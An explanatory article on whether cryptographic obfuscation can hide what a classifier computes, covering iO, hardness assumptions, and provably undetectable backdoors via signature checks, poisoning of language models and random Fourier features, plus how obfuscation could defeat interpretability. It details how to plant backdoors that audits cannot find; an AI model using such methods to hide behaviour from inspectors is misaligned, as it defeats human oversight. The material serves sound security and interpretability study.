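# Can obfuscation hide what a machine-learning classifier computes? Consequences for inspecting and verifying models

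## What obfuscation can hide about a classifier: its code, its behaviour, or both

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its workings are hard to extract. Software vendors use informal versions, such as scrambling variable names and adding unnecessary steps to the code, to slow down copying. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have also studied obfuscation mathematically, with exact definitions of what an obfuscated program hides.

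A machine-learning classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a scan, a loan application or an email, and returns a label, in the simplest case a single bit. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, so even they may not know how it arrives at its labels. Regulators, customers and researchers often want to inspect how it works. Obfuscation matters to them because a developer could, in principle, give them a complete working model that nobody can read.

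The same classifier can be written in several ways. Most people would write it as a neural network, as a list of layers and the numbers (weights) by which each layer multiplies its inputs. It can also be written as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any neural network that runs on a digital computer can be converted into a Boolean circuit that behaves identically, because the computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits and multiplies with logic gates. The circuit is much longer to write down. Most cryptographic theorems about obfuscation concern circuits, and this conversion allows them to be applied to neural networks.

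An examiner with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, as with a model behind a web interface. White-box access gives the examiner the model's full description, including its architecture and weights. It includes black-box access, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. The most ambitious goal of obfuscation is to hand over the full description while revealing no more than black-box access would.

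How much obfuscation hinders an examiner also depends heavily on what the examiner wants to know. Some examiners want to know how the model computes its answers. Others, such as a hospital buying a scan classifier, may care about little beyond what it outputs on the inputs it will ordinarily meet. Someone who suspects a backdoor, a modification that changes the output on certain rare inputs and leaves the model otherwise almost unchanged, needs to know whether the model behaves differently on inputs that nobody is checking.

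### Obfuscated code still runs

An obfuscated classifier gives the same output as the original on every input, so obfuscation doesn't affect ordinary testing, which doesn't require knowing how the model works. Suppose a model mislabels 1% of the cases a hospital sees, and the hospital tests it on 300 randomly chosen cases with known answers. The chance that the model labels all 300 correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whether or not it is obfuscated.

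Nappa (2026), in *Endogenous Interpretation*, states as a lemma that rewriting an executable program while preserving some chosen observable behaviour cannot remove the information needed to reproduce that behaviour, though it may remove anything else. The lemma follows immediately from the definitions, as Nappa acknowledges, but it distinguishes losing information about how a program was written from losing its behaviour, which are easy to confuse. Compilers and obfuscators do destroy names, data types, module structure and traces of the programmer's intent, but they can't destroy the behaviour if the result is still supposed to run. Nappa is writing about compiled software, but the lemma doesn't depend on the software being compiled. The exception is a program that fetches part of its computation from outside, for example a decryption key from the machine it runs on. The file alone then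 doesn't determine the behaviour, and the examiner has to count the surroundings as part of the program.

Nappa cautions that even an analyst who sees the machine's complete internal state at every step while a program runs sees it only for the inputs that somebody tried.

A developer cannot use obfuscation to hide every function, because some can be reconstructed from their outputs alone. One example is a model that returns a score b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It returns b when every input is zero, and b + wᵢ when the input has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. So n + 1 queries recover every parameter, which means 785 queries for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. No obfuscator can keep this function secret, because anyone can run the same queries on the obfuscated code. Obfuscation could still hide how the original program calculated the score, but that conceals little once the formula is known.

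### One secret input among 2¹²⁸

The situation is different for rare inputs. For example, two classifiers, Z and P, might both take 128-bit inputs. Z outputs 0 on every input. P outputs 1 on a single string s, which its builder drew at random and kept secret, and 0 on all other inputs.

Testing is very unlikely to tell them apart. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so after q different queries the tester has tried s with probability q/2¹²⁸. A trillion queries per second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10²⁹, giving roughly a one in a billion chance of finding s.

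In plain code the difference is obvious. As a circuit, P has a NOT gate on every input wire where s has a 0, followed by a tree of AND gates that joins all 128 wires. The positions of the NOT gates reveal s. As a neural network, P can be a single neuron with weight +1 wherever s has a 1, weight −1 wherever s has a 0, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s in s. Only the input s reaches the threshold, and the examiner can read s from the signs of the weights.

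Now suppose the builder uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces that value, except with negligible probability. The builder stores y = f(s) and removes s from the code. Given an input x, the program computes f(x) and outputs 1 if the result equals y. As long as f never sends two inputs to the same value, this program computes exactly the function P. An examiner who reads every line of it still can't find s. Websites store passwords in much the same way, as hashes.

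The examiner still learns that the comparison exists. This is suspicious, because an honest always-zero classifier has no use for a hash, but it doesn't prove that any input passes the comparison. A builder can also make it impossible to determine whether one does.

A builder can hide whether a program accepts any input by using a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. No polynomial-time algorithm can tell this string from truly random bits noticeably better than by guessing, so the two are called computationally indistinguishable. Suppose G stretches 128 bits to 256. One version of the program stores G(s) for a random seed s, and outputs 1 when G(x) equals the stored value and 0 otherwise. A dummy version has the same code but stores 256 random bits. G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, so except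 with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the dummy outputs 0 on every input. Anyone who could efficiently tell the two programs apart could also tell the output of G from random bits, which we assume nobody can do efficiently. An examiner with full white-box access therefore cannot efficiently decide whether an accepted input exists.

In a digital signature scheme, the owner holds a secret signing key and everyone else gets a public verification key. The owner can sign any message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new message. A program that contains only the verification key can therefore recognise inputs that its readers cannot produce, and backdoors with a signature check rely on this.

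Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in late 2026. Pseudorandom generators and signature schemes need no further assumption, since cryptographers know how to build both from any one-way function.

### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

The secret-string program needed a trick designed for that one function. What people would really like is a general obfuscator that takes any program and makes its code as uninformative as a web interface. The formal version of this wish is virtual black-box obfuscation. Write O(C) for the obfuscated form of a program C. For every efficient algorithm A that receives O(C), there has to be an efficient simulator S that can only submit queries to C and does practically as well:

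| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1] | is negligible,

where S^C means S with black-box access to C, and negligible means smaller than one over any polynomial in the length of the secrets. In other words, any yes-or-no fact that someone can work out from the code, someone else could have worked out from queries.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program except its input-output behaviour. Their counterexample works because anyone who has a program's code can use that code as an input.

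Program C outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input, where α and β are two long random strings. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. An examiner who has the obfuscated code of both can run D on the code of C and get 1, however thoroughly C was scrambled, because the scrambled program still turns α into β. If someone replaces C with a program that always outputs 0, the same experiment gives 0, so the examiner can tell the two cases apart using only the obfuscated code.

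Queries are not enough to distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. To get any other output from C, the examiner has to guess α. To get a 1 from D, the examiner has to submit a program that outputs β on α, without knowing either string. Each attempt succeeds with exponentially small probability, so under black-box access C looks just like the always-zero program. The obfuscated code reveals a fact that queries do not, so the obfuscation does not meet the definition.

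The last step is to combine the two programs into one, with an extra input that selects whether the C part or the D part runs. Anyone who has the code can make a copy, fix its selector to C, and give that copy to the D part of the original as input. This doesn't work directly for Boolean circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed size and can't take in a description of itself. Barak and colleagues therefore added a component that computes single gates on encrypted bits, which lets the examiner run the circuit on an encrypted α gate by gate. This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist.

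The counterexample is very contrived, and nobody would train a model like it. The theorem also doesn't exclude good obfuscation for particular functions, such as the secret-string classifier. But unobfuscatable functions don't require complex circuits. Under further cryptographic assumptions, Barak and colleagues found them even among threshold circuits of constant depth. A threshold gate is a neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum passes a cut-off, so under these assumptions there is no general virtual black-box obfuscator for neural networks, even those with a fixed number of layers. Barak and colleagues also ruled out approximate obfuscators, which let the obfuscated program make occasional mistakes that a classifier could easily tolerate.

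### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper from 2001 contains a weaker definition that survived. Take two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size that give the same output on every input. An obfuscator achieves indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, if its results on the two are computationally indistinguishable. For every polynomial-time algorithm A,

| Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] | is negligible.

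This guarantees only that nobody can work out which of several equivalent programs the obfuscated code came from. It doesn't specify any particular information that stays secret.

A very slow obfuscator illustrates the definition. Given a circuit C, it goes through all possible circuits in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. Equivalent circuits therefore produce the same output, which contains no trace of how the original computed the function. This obfuscator satisfies the definition perfectly, but it takes exponential time unless P = NP.

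Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient iO is "best-possible" obfuscation, meaning that its output reveals no more than the output of any other obfuscator of comparable size. Let O be another obfuscator. O(C) computes the same function as C, so if we pad C with useless gates until it is as large as O(C), then iO(C) and iO(O(C)) are computationally indistinguishable. Anyone who has O(C) can compute iO(O(C)), so an examiner could also learn from O(C) whatever they can learn from iO(C).

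Even the best possible obfuscation of a scoring model conceals nothing about the function it computes if 785 queries are enough to rebuild the model.

However, iO works extremely well for the secret-string classifier. Z always outputs 0, and P outputs 1 only on s. We pad all the programs below to the same size and assume that G maps different seeds to different outputs.

1. Start with iO(Z). Replace Z by the dummy program that compares G(x) with 256 coin flips. The dummy almost certainly outputs 0 on everything, just like Z, so by the definition of iO nobody notices the swap.
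2. Replace the coin flips by G(s). Anyone who noticed would be able to tell the output of G from random bits.
3. This program outputs 1 on s and nowhere else, so it computes the same function as P. Replace it by P. By the definition of iO, again, nobody notices.

No step in the chain from iO(Z) to iO(P) is detectable. The definition of iO does not directly cover Z and P, because they compute different functions, but the pseudorandom generator connects them, given that s is random and unknown to the examiner. The suspicious hash comparison is also hidden, since the final program is an obfuscation of P that looks like an obfuscation of a program that does nothing.

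For over a decade all this was theory about an object that nobody knew how to build efficiently. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a construction based on multilinear maps, but other researchers later broke the assumption behind it. From 2016 Huijia Lin worked on versions that needed less and less from these maps. Finally Aayush Jain, Lin and Amit Sahai released a construction in 2020, published in 2021, whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

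- Learning with errors (LWE). Take many random linear equations in a secret vector, modulo some number, and add a small random error to each right-hand side. Nobody can efficiently tell the results from random numbers.
- Learning parity with noise, in a variant over a large prime field. The equations are similar, but most right-hand sides are exact and a small fraction are off by an arbitrary amount.
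- A pseudorandom generator of a very simple kind, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits, although the output is much longer than the input.
- The symmetric external Diffie–Hellman assumption (SXDH). This concerns two groups, in practice built from elliptic curves, with a "pairing" that combines an element of each into an element of a third group. Given g, gᵃ and gᵇ in either of the two groups, nobody can efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.

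The proof requires these assumptions to hold with subexponential security, meaning against attackers who may run for time 2^(n^ε) for some fixed ε > 0, not just polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break SXDH. Some alternative constructions might withstand one, but they rely on less established assumptions.

### What it costs

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, the security technologist Schneier (2020) called the result exciting but "not even remotely close to being practical". He wrote that simple calculations would take days of computing.

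Earlier candidates give some idea of the scale. In 2017, obfuscating a function that takes the AND of 32 input bits took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program, although running it took only 77 milliseconds. The security level was 80 bits, which is low by current standards. For the AES encryption circuit at 128 bits, the estimates were 18 petabytes of code and about 272 years for one evaluation.

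AES takes tens of thousands of gates. Even a very small image classifier, with 28-by-28-pixel inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, needs tens of millions for its first layer alone. That layer performs 78,400 multiplications, each of which takes a few hundred gates at 8-bit precision. The 2017 figures predate the Jain–Lin–Sahai construction and don't give precise estimates for later designs, but the gap to close is very large.

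Researchers are trying to make obfuscation faster. Diamond iO, a design that Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi published in 2025, replaces a slow recursive encryption step with matrix operations, but its security proof relied on a new assumption, which gives up part of what made the 2020 result attractive. Schneier compared obfuscation to fully homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data that was at first far too slow to be practical and then improved by many orders of magnitude. He guessed that obfuscation might need twenty to thirty years to make similar progress. The cryptographer Chris Peikert replied under the post that homomorphic encryption had made its progress in one decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation.

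### From cryptography to interpretability

The idea entered AI safety as a worry about interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network produces its outputs from its weights and internal activity. In a 2022 forum discussion of how an AI system might evade interpretability tools, one commenter brought up the impossibility theorem of Barak and colleagues. The commenter added that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible in principle and would probably be enough to defeat interpretability, but advised readers to check with a cryptographer.

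This is mostly right about how a model computes. Suppose two networks of equal size give the same label on every input, but one uses a mechanism an auditor would accept and the other uses one the auditor would reject. Once both are obfuscated with iO, no efficient tool can tell which is which.

Obfuscation does not prevent all inspection, because an auditor can still test the model's outputs. For example, an auditor can show, without reading any code, that the model turns down too many loan applicants from one district. A developer would also have to apply indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) deliberately after training. The result would be a huge Boolean circuit that looks nothing like a neural network, and an auditor who received such a file would almost certainly notice. Obfuscating a model so that the result is still a usable neural network is a separate problem.

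### The hardness assumptions at the end of 2026

Everything above depends on certain problems being computationally hard. In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on established cryptography, so we next consider which of these hardness assumptions they affect.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's press release, reproduced with early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding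 their methods, but they said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected.

Outsiders have had to infer what the NSA didn't state. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) uses the agency's list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems to conclude that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency doesn't single out RSA, the other widely used public-key system, and accepts the larger elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more pessimistic and told readers to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

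For iO, the relevant entry on the NSA's list is "pairing-based cryptography", because SXDH is an assumption about pairing groups. Valsorda sees the entry as another hint about 256-bit curves, since most pairing systems use groups of about that size.

The evidence doesn't show that iO is broken. Anthropic and OpenAI mention neither SXDH nor obfuscation, and neither do the NSA passages that Valsorda and Tsai quote. If the attack is a speed-up that weakens 256-bit curves but can be offset by using a larger curve, the assumption behind the theorem may survive. If it is an efficient method against elliptic-curve groups of every size, SXDH is false and the Jain–Lin–Sahai proof no longer supports iO. The NSA's tolerance of P-384 fits the first possibility somewhat better, but it is weak evidence.

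LWE looks more secure. In November Anthropic shared results on lattices, the geometric structures behind LWE, with outside cryptographers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most prominent result is a quantum algorithm against certain structured lattices, the type that NIST's standards use. Its running time grows much more slowly than anyone had expected as the structured components get larger. It is useless at real key sizes, since even the smallest standard parameters would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The Jain–Lin–Sahai construction uses plain LWE, which corresponds to unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better classical or quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and the group counts this as meaningful evidence that those systems are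 secure. It is weaker evidence for iO, which relies on a stronger assumption, a version of LWE with far smaller errors relative to the modulus than mainstream encryption needs.

In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment takes time exponential in the number of variables. This does not by itself contradict the subexponential security that the iO proof assumes. The proof requires hardness only on the order of 2^(n^ε) for a small ε, and an algorithm can beat every exponential 2^(cn) and still be much slower than that. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a size no computer will ever be able to store.

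The simpler tools are the least vulnerable, because they don't depend on any particular scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard. Neither attack affects systems in use or shows that one-way functions don't exist. Someone who wants to hide a signature check in a classifier now has good reason to avoid 256-bit elliptic curves, and could use ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, instead.

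## A classifier with a hidden signature check

The secret-string classifier accepts a single input, and anyone who sees that input can reuse it. Digital signatures allow a much more useful backdoor, because whoever holds the signing key can turn any input into a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a backdoor and proves that testing cannot find it.

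In their example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank holds back some applications with known outcomes and tests the classifier on them. The classifier is accurate, so it passes easily. But Snoogle has also built in a way to get any loan approved, and can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details of their application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

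### How a valid signature overrides the classifier

Underneath is an honestly trained classifier h, which outputs +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The model that Snoogle delivers, h̃, also contains the verification key of a signature scheme, while Snoogle keeps the signing key. The delivered model reads the same bits in two ways. For h they are an ordinary application. For the signature check they are a message w, one extra bit y and a candidate signature σ:

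h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

An honest application also has bits in the positions where the check reads σ, but they practically never form a valid signature, so h determines the output. When the signature is valid, y alone determines the output. The signing key is therefore the backdoor key. With n-bit signatures, turning an application into one that triggers the backdoor changes at most n + 1 bits.

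This is a small change only if the input is much longer than the signature, and a loan form with five fields has little room for one. The last two digits of an amount hold fewer than 7 bits, while a signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits. Snoogle would need a form with more data that can be changed slightly, such as one with scanned documents attached.

### A million tests

Suppose signatures are 128 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random test then contains a valid signature with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the chance that at least one of a million random tests does is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

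Random tests are the easy case for Snoogle, though. A clever tester could choose each input in light of the earlier outputs, and the theorem covers this too. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable, relative to an honest training procedure, if for every efficient tester A that can only submit inputs and see outputs,

| Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1] | is negligible,

where h comes from the honest procedure and h̃ from the dishonest one. The proof is short. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who notices a difference must at some point have submitted one. Anyone could run that tester, go through its queries with the public verification key, and pull out a signature made without the signing key. That would be a forgery, which a secure signature scheme rules out.

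The argument holds for any h, however Snoogle trained it. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, so under that assumption any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The result also limits tests of robustness. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs they misclassify because of a small change. Even if a training method produced a classifier with no adversarial examples, Snoogle could add its check to that classifier, and every application would then have a near neighbour that gets the opposite decision. No efficient tester without the key could find such a neighbour.

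### Why a customer can't copy the trick

A Snoogle customer might compare an application before and after "cleaning", work out the method and sell the same service for less. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler check that has this weakness. It compares features of the input with a fixed secret pattern, which someone with enough triggers could reconstruct. A signature check avoids this problem because a signature on one application does not help anyone sign another.

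Goldwasser and colleagues formally define non-replicability by comparing two people. One gets the delivered model and as many triggers as they ask for, and the other gets only the model. Each tries to find two similar inputs with different outputs, and the first person may not hand back a trigger they received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, whatever method the first person uses, the second has one that succeeds practically as often. Requiring that nobody can find such a pair would be too strict, because the honest classifier h may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone can look for.

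The proof shows that the second person doesn't need Snoogle. The second person generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the first person's method on that copy. Whenever the method needs a trigger, the second person makes one with the new signing key. The resulting pair of inputs can't rely on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must exploit a weakness of h itself, so it also works on Snoogle's original model. The argument needs a signature scheme in which nobody can even turn one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme too.

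### The check is in plain view

Suppose the bank demands the code. Snoogle has not disguised the check. Kim, one of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the check could be Python code like "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different".

The bank can read this line and the verification key next to it, but it can't produce a single application that the model gets wrong because of the line. The key is public by design, so reading it doesn't help the bank find one. An auditor could test how the previous section's obfuscated loan model treated a district without being able to read its code, whereas no test can reveal the behaviour that matters in this model, even though its code is readable.

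A bank that has the code can still reject the model or delete the check. It can also run the check over its old applications and identify every customer who bought an approval, since the bank can use the verification key to recognise triggers just as Snoogle can. But it can't demonstrate a wrong decision on demand, so an audit rule that accepts only a failing input as proof of a backdoor would clear Snoogle.

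Another fix, which requires no search for triggers, is to write zeros or random bits over the part of the input that could carry a signature. Choi and Wu (2026) suggest this in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another of the four researchers. The bank has to know which part to overwrite, and the classifier loses any real information it held. Training the model further is less promising, since most natural versions of the check survive it.

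This construction lacks white-box undetectability, a much stronger property. It would require that nobody could efficiently tell the delivered model from an honestly trained one, even with the model's full description. Honest training does not produce signature checks, so the check distinguishes the two. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the check. Human inspectors may find it harder than that. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) plant non-cryptographic trigger checks in a model's code. They cite earlier studies in which such checks were hard to detect even in simple architectures, and they consider detection harder still in large models with many interacting modules.

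Goldwasser and colleagues considered making the check less conspicuous. With certain lattice-based signatures, the verification fits into a four-layer network, so adding it does not deepen a classifier that already has at least four layers. They think the result looks more like a trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. They also note that obfuscating the check with iO would not by itself be enough for a proof. Backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training avoid the problem because they need no check. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the backdoored model has no separate branch that an auditor could identify.

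### Signature checks in image classifiers

The 2022 paper is purely theoretical. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) put a signature check next to working image classifiers and tested the result. They used two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), and hid messages and signatures in pixel changes too small to see.

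Without a valid signature, the classifier was as accurate as before, at about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet. Adding a valid signature reduced accuracy to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is far below the 10% expected from random guessing because the signed message contains the correct label, which the check uses to pick a wrong label.

The signatures pose a practical problem. Ed25519 signatures fit into both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but the scheme uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, which the NSA's December advisory seems to put in doubt. Anyone able to break the curve could compute the signing key from the verification key in the code, and then make triggers. Ngo and colleagues also tried Dilithium2, a forerunner of NIST's ML-DSA standard. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, or about 19,000 bits, which is too long to hide in the 3,072 colour values of a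 CIFAR-10 image. They fit into ImageNet images, but extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image with a small network.

This delay matters because the definition of black-box undetectability covers only inputs and outputs. The model has to look for a signature in every image, so a customer who times it might notice that something is wrong. Ngo and colleagues expect that better methods of hiding and extracting the data would shorten the delay.

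Ngo and colleagues also propose legitimate uses for the same check. One is a watermark that lets a developer prove ownership of a copied model. The model returns predetermined wrong labels on 100 chosen images, but only if they come with valid signatures. The labels matched every time with the signatures, while without them 14% matched on the CIFAR-10 model and none on the ImageNet model. Another use is a login, where users without the right key get accuracy no better than guessing. Because a signature check can have an innocent purpose, an auditor who finds one has to examine what it does to the output. A thief who has the model's files can remove the check, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes strictly require black-box access.

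Peter Bajcsy and Maxime Bros at NIST built a web page where users can plant this kind of backdoor, with its signature check, in a simulated network and try out defences (*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, 2024).

### Getting a check into the weights

In these image classifiers, the check is a separate program beside the network. Snoogle might prefer to train the check into the network so that there is no extra program to find. Attackers usually train in a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding triggers to the training data along with the response they want.

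Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that training on labelled examples can't install a check that is hard to learn, because a training run that installs a check this way has, in effect, learned it from the examples. If the run works for the attacker, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat it and get an equally good copy of the check.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule, and the defender trained the same model to recognise such lists. One rule was easy and asked whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other took a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, and asked whether the result was at least 512. Accuracy on new lists, after training with 10,000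 triggers, was as follows:

| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the weighted sum, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models got 82–87% of their training lists right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment only shows that the rule is hard to learn with this kind of training. That is the relevant kind, however, and it has also failed on real cryptography. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a 2025 talk, Shamir describes repeated attempts to train networks to compute the AES encryption algorithm. Every attempt produced a network that memorised its examples and could not handle new inputs. The proof offers defenders limited reassurance because it assumes the defender has a supply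 of labelled triggers, which a bank wouldn't normally have.

An attacker who wants a cryptographic check inside the network therefore has to write it into the weights directly. Researchers have done this with transformers, the networks behind language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find a trigger in these models, even with access to the weights, but the models are not fully white-box undetectable.

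Writing cryptography into weights creates a new problem for the attacker, because signature schemes work on bits but a neural network accepts any real number. Goldwasser and colleagues assumed inputs of 0s and 1s, and Shamir comments that "while technically correct, they missed all the fun". If the single neuron that recognises a secret 128-bit string accepts only 0s and 1s, finding the string takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ queries. If it accepts real numbers, finding the string takes 128 queries, because pushing one input far beyond its normal range reveals the sign of that input's weight.

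In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the paper behind Shamir's talk, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to break AES when it is built as a neural network in the most natural way. Their attack succeeded every time. They also found a repair that adds only a few layers and forces the output to zero whenever an input is too far from both 0 and 1. Shamir explains that, for a signature check, this repair guarantees that anyone who finds a real-valued forgery could also find an ordinary one.

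That guarantee holds for exact real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, used rounding to extract key material from the repaired AES network with 128 queries, in all four number formats they tried. They blocked the attack with a small change, but it is still unknown whether any version is provably secure under rounding. The attack doesn't break the backdoor, because a signature check has no secret key to extract. Still, a bank that suspects a signature check in the weights could try inputs that no customer would send, with 0.3 or −7 where the check expects 0 or 1.

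## Backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training

An auditor who reads the model can detect Snoogle's backdoor by finding the signature check. Snoogle would leave less to find if it ran the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and interfered only with the random numbers that the program draws. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that Snoogle can plant a backdoor this way in one simple kind of classifier. Under a standard assumption about lattices, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to an auditor who also has all the training data.

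### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced this kind of classifier in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which label a new input by measuring how similar it is to the training examples. That gets slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht found that a layer of random cosine waves approximates the similarity measure well enough for a fast linear method to do the rest. The classifier computes

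h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) ).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and sgn returns the sign of the total, +1 or −1. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, so the gᵢ and bᵢ keep their initial random values. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer of m cosine neurons, whose incoming weights are the random gᵢ.

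An auditor who inspects such a model expects the gᵢ to look like Gaussian noise, so Snoogle needs numbers that look like it but contain a secret.

### Flipping every cosine at once

Snoogle first picks a secret list of d numbers, the backdoor key k. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ lands very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds k to the input. For each cosine this gives

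cos(2π(⟨g, x + k⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, k⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

A cosine repeats every period, so the whole periods in 2π⟨g, k⟩ have no effect, and the remaining half period flips its sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the cosine is cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ is 3.5, adding the key changes 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81.

This happens to all m cosines together, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever the weights wᵢ are, and the label flips. The model processes a triggered input with the same arithmetic as any other input, and no line of code or group of neurons checks for the key.

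The inner products ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ are only approximately half-integers, and the errors add up over the m cosines. If each inner product is off by at most τ and the squares of the weights sum to 1, the total can be off by an amount of order τ√m. An input whose total was closer to zero than that may keep its label. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that honest training leaves no input that close to the boundary, and they can make τ as small as one over any chosen polynomial in d.

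The key can also leave most of the input unchanged. If the input has 10,000 values, one permitted choice of key changes only 100 of them, by about 2 units each. But a key that changes fewer values is easier for an attacker to search for. In this example, the secret lies in a space of 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

### Why the weights pass for noise

The proof rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. It is a version of LWE with real numbers. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d Gaussian numbers. In one case z is simply a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other case

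z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction (a list of d numbers with length 1), γ is a fixed number of at least 2√d, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part survives. The task is to say which case it is. With d = 100 and γ = 20, moving y by one unit along s takes z through its whole range twenty times, so z looks unrelated to y for anyone who doesn't know s.

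Snoogle can get its gᵢ from the second case by keeping only the y whose z is close to 1/2. For these, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, so γs can serve as the key. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along s, the points lie in thin parallel layers, which are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart in the example. Viewed from any other direction, the layers blur into a normal bell curve.

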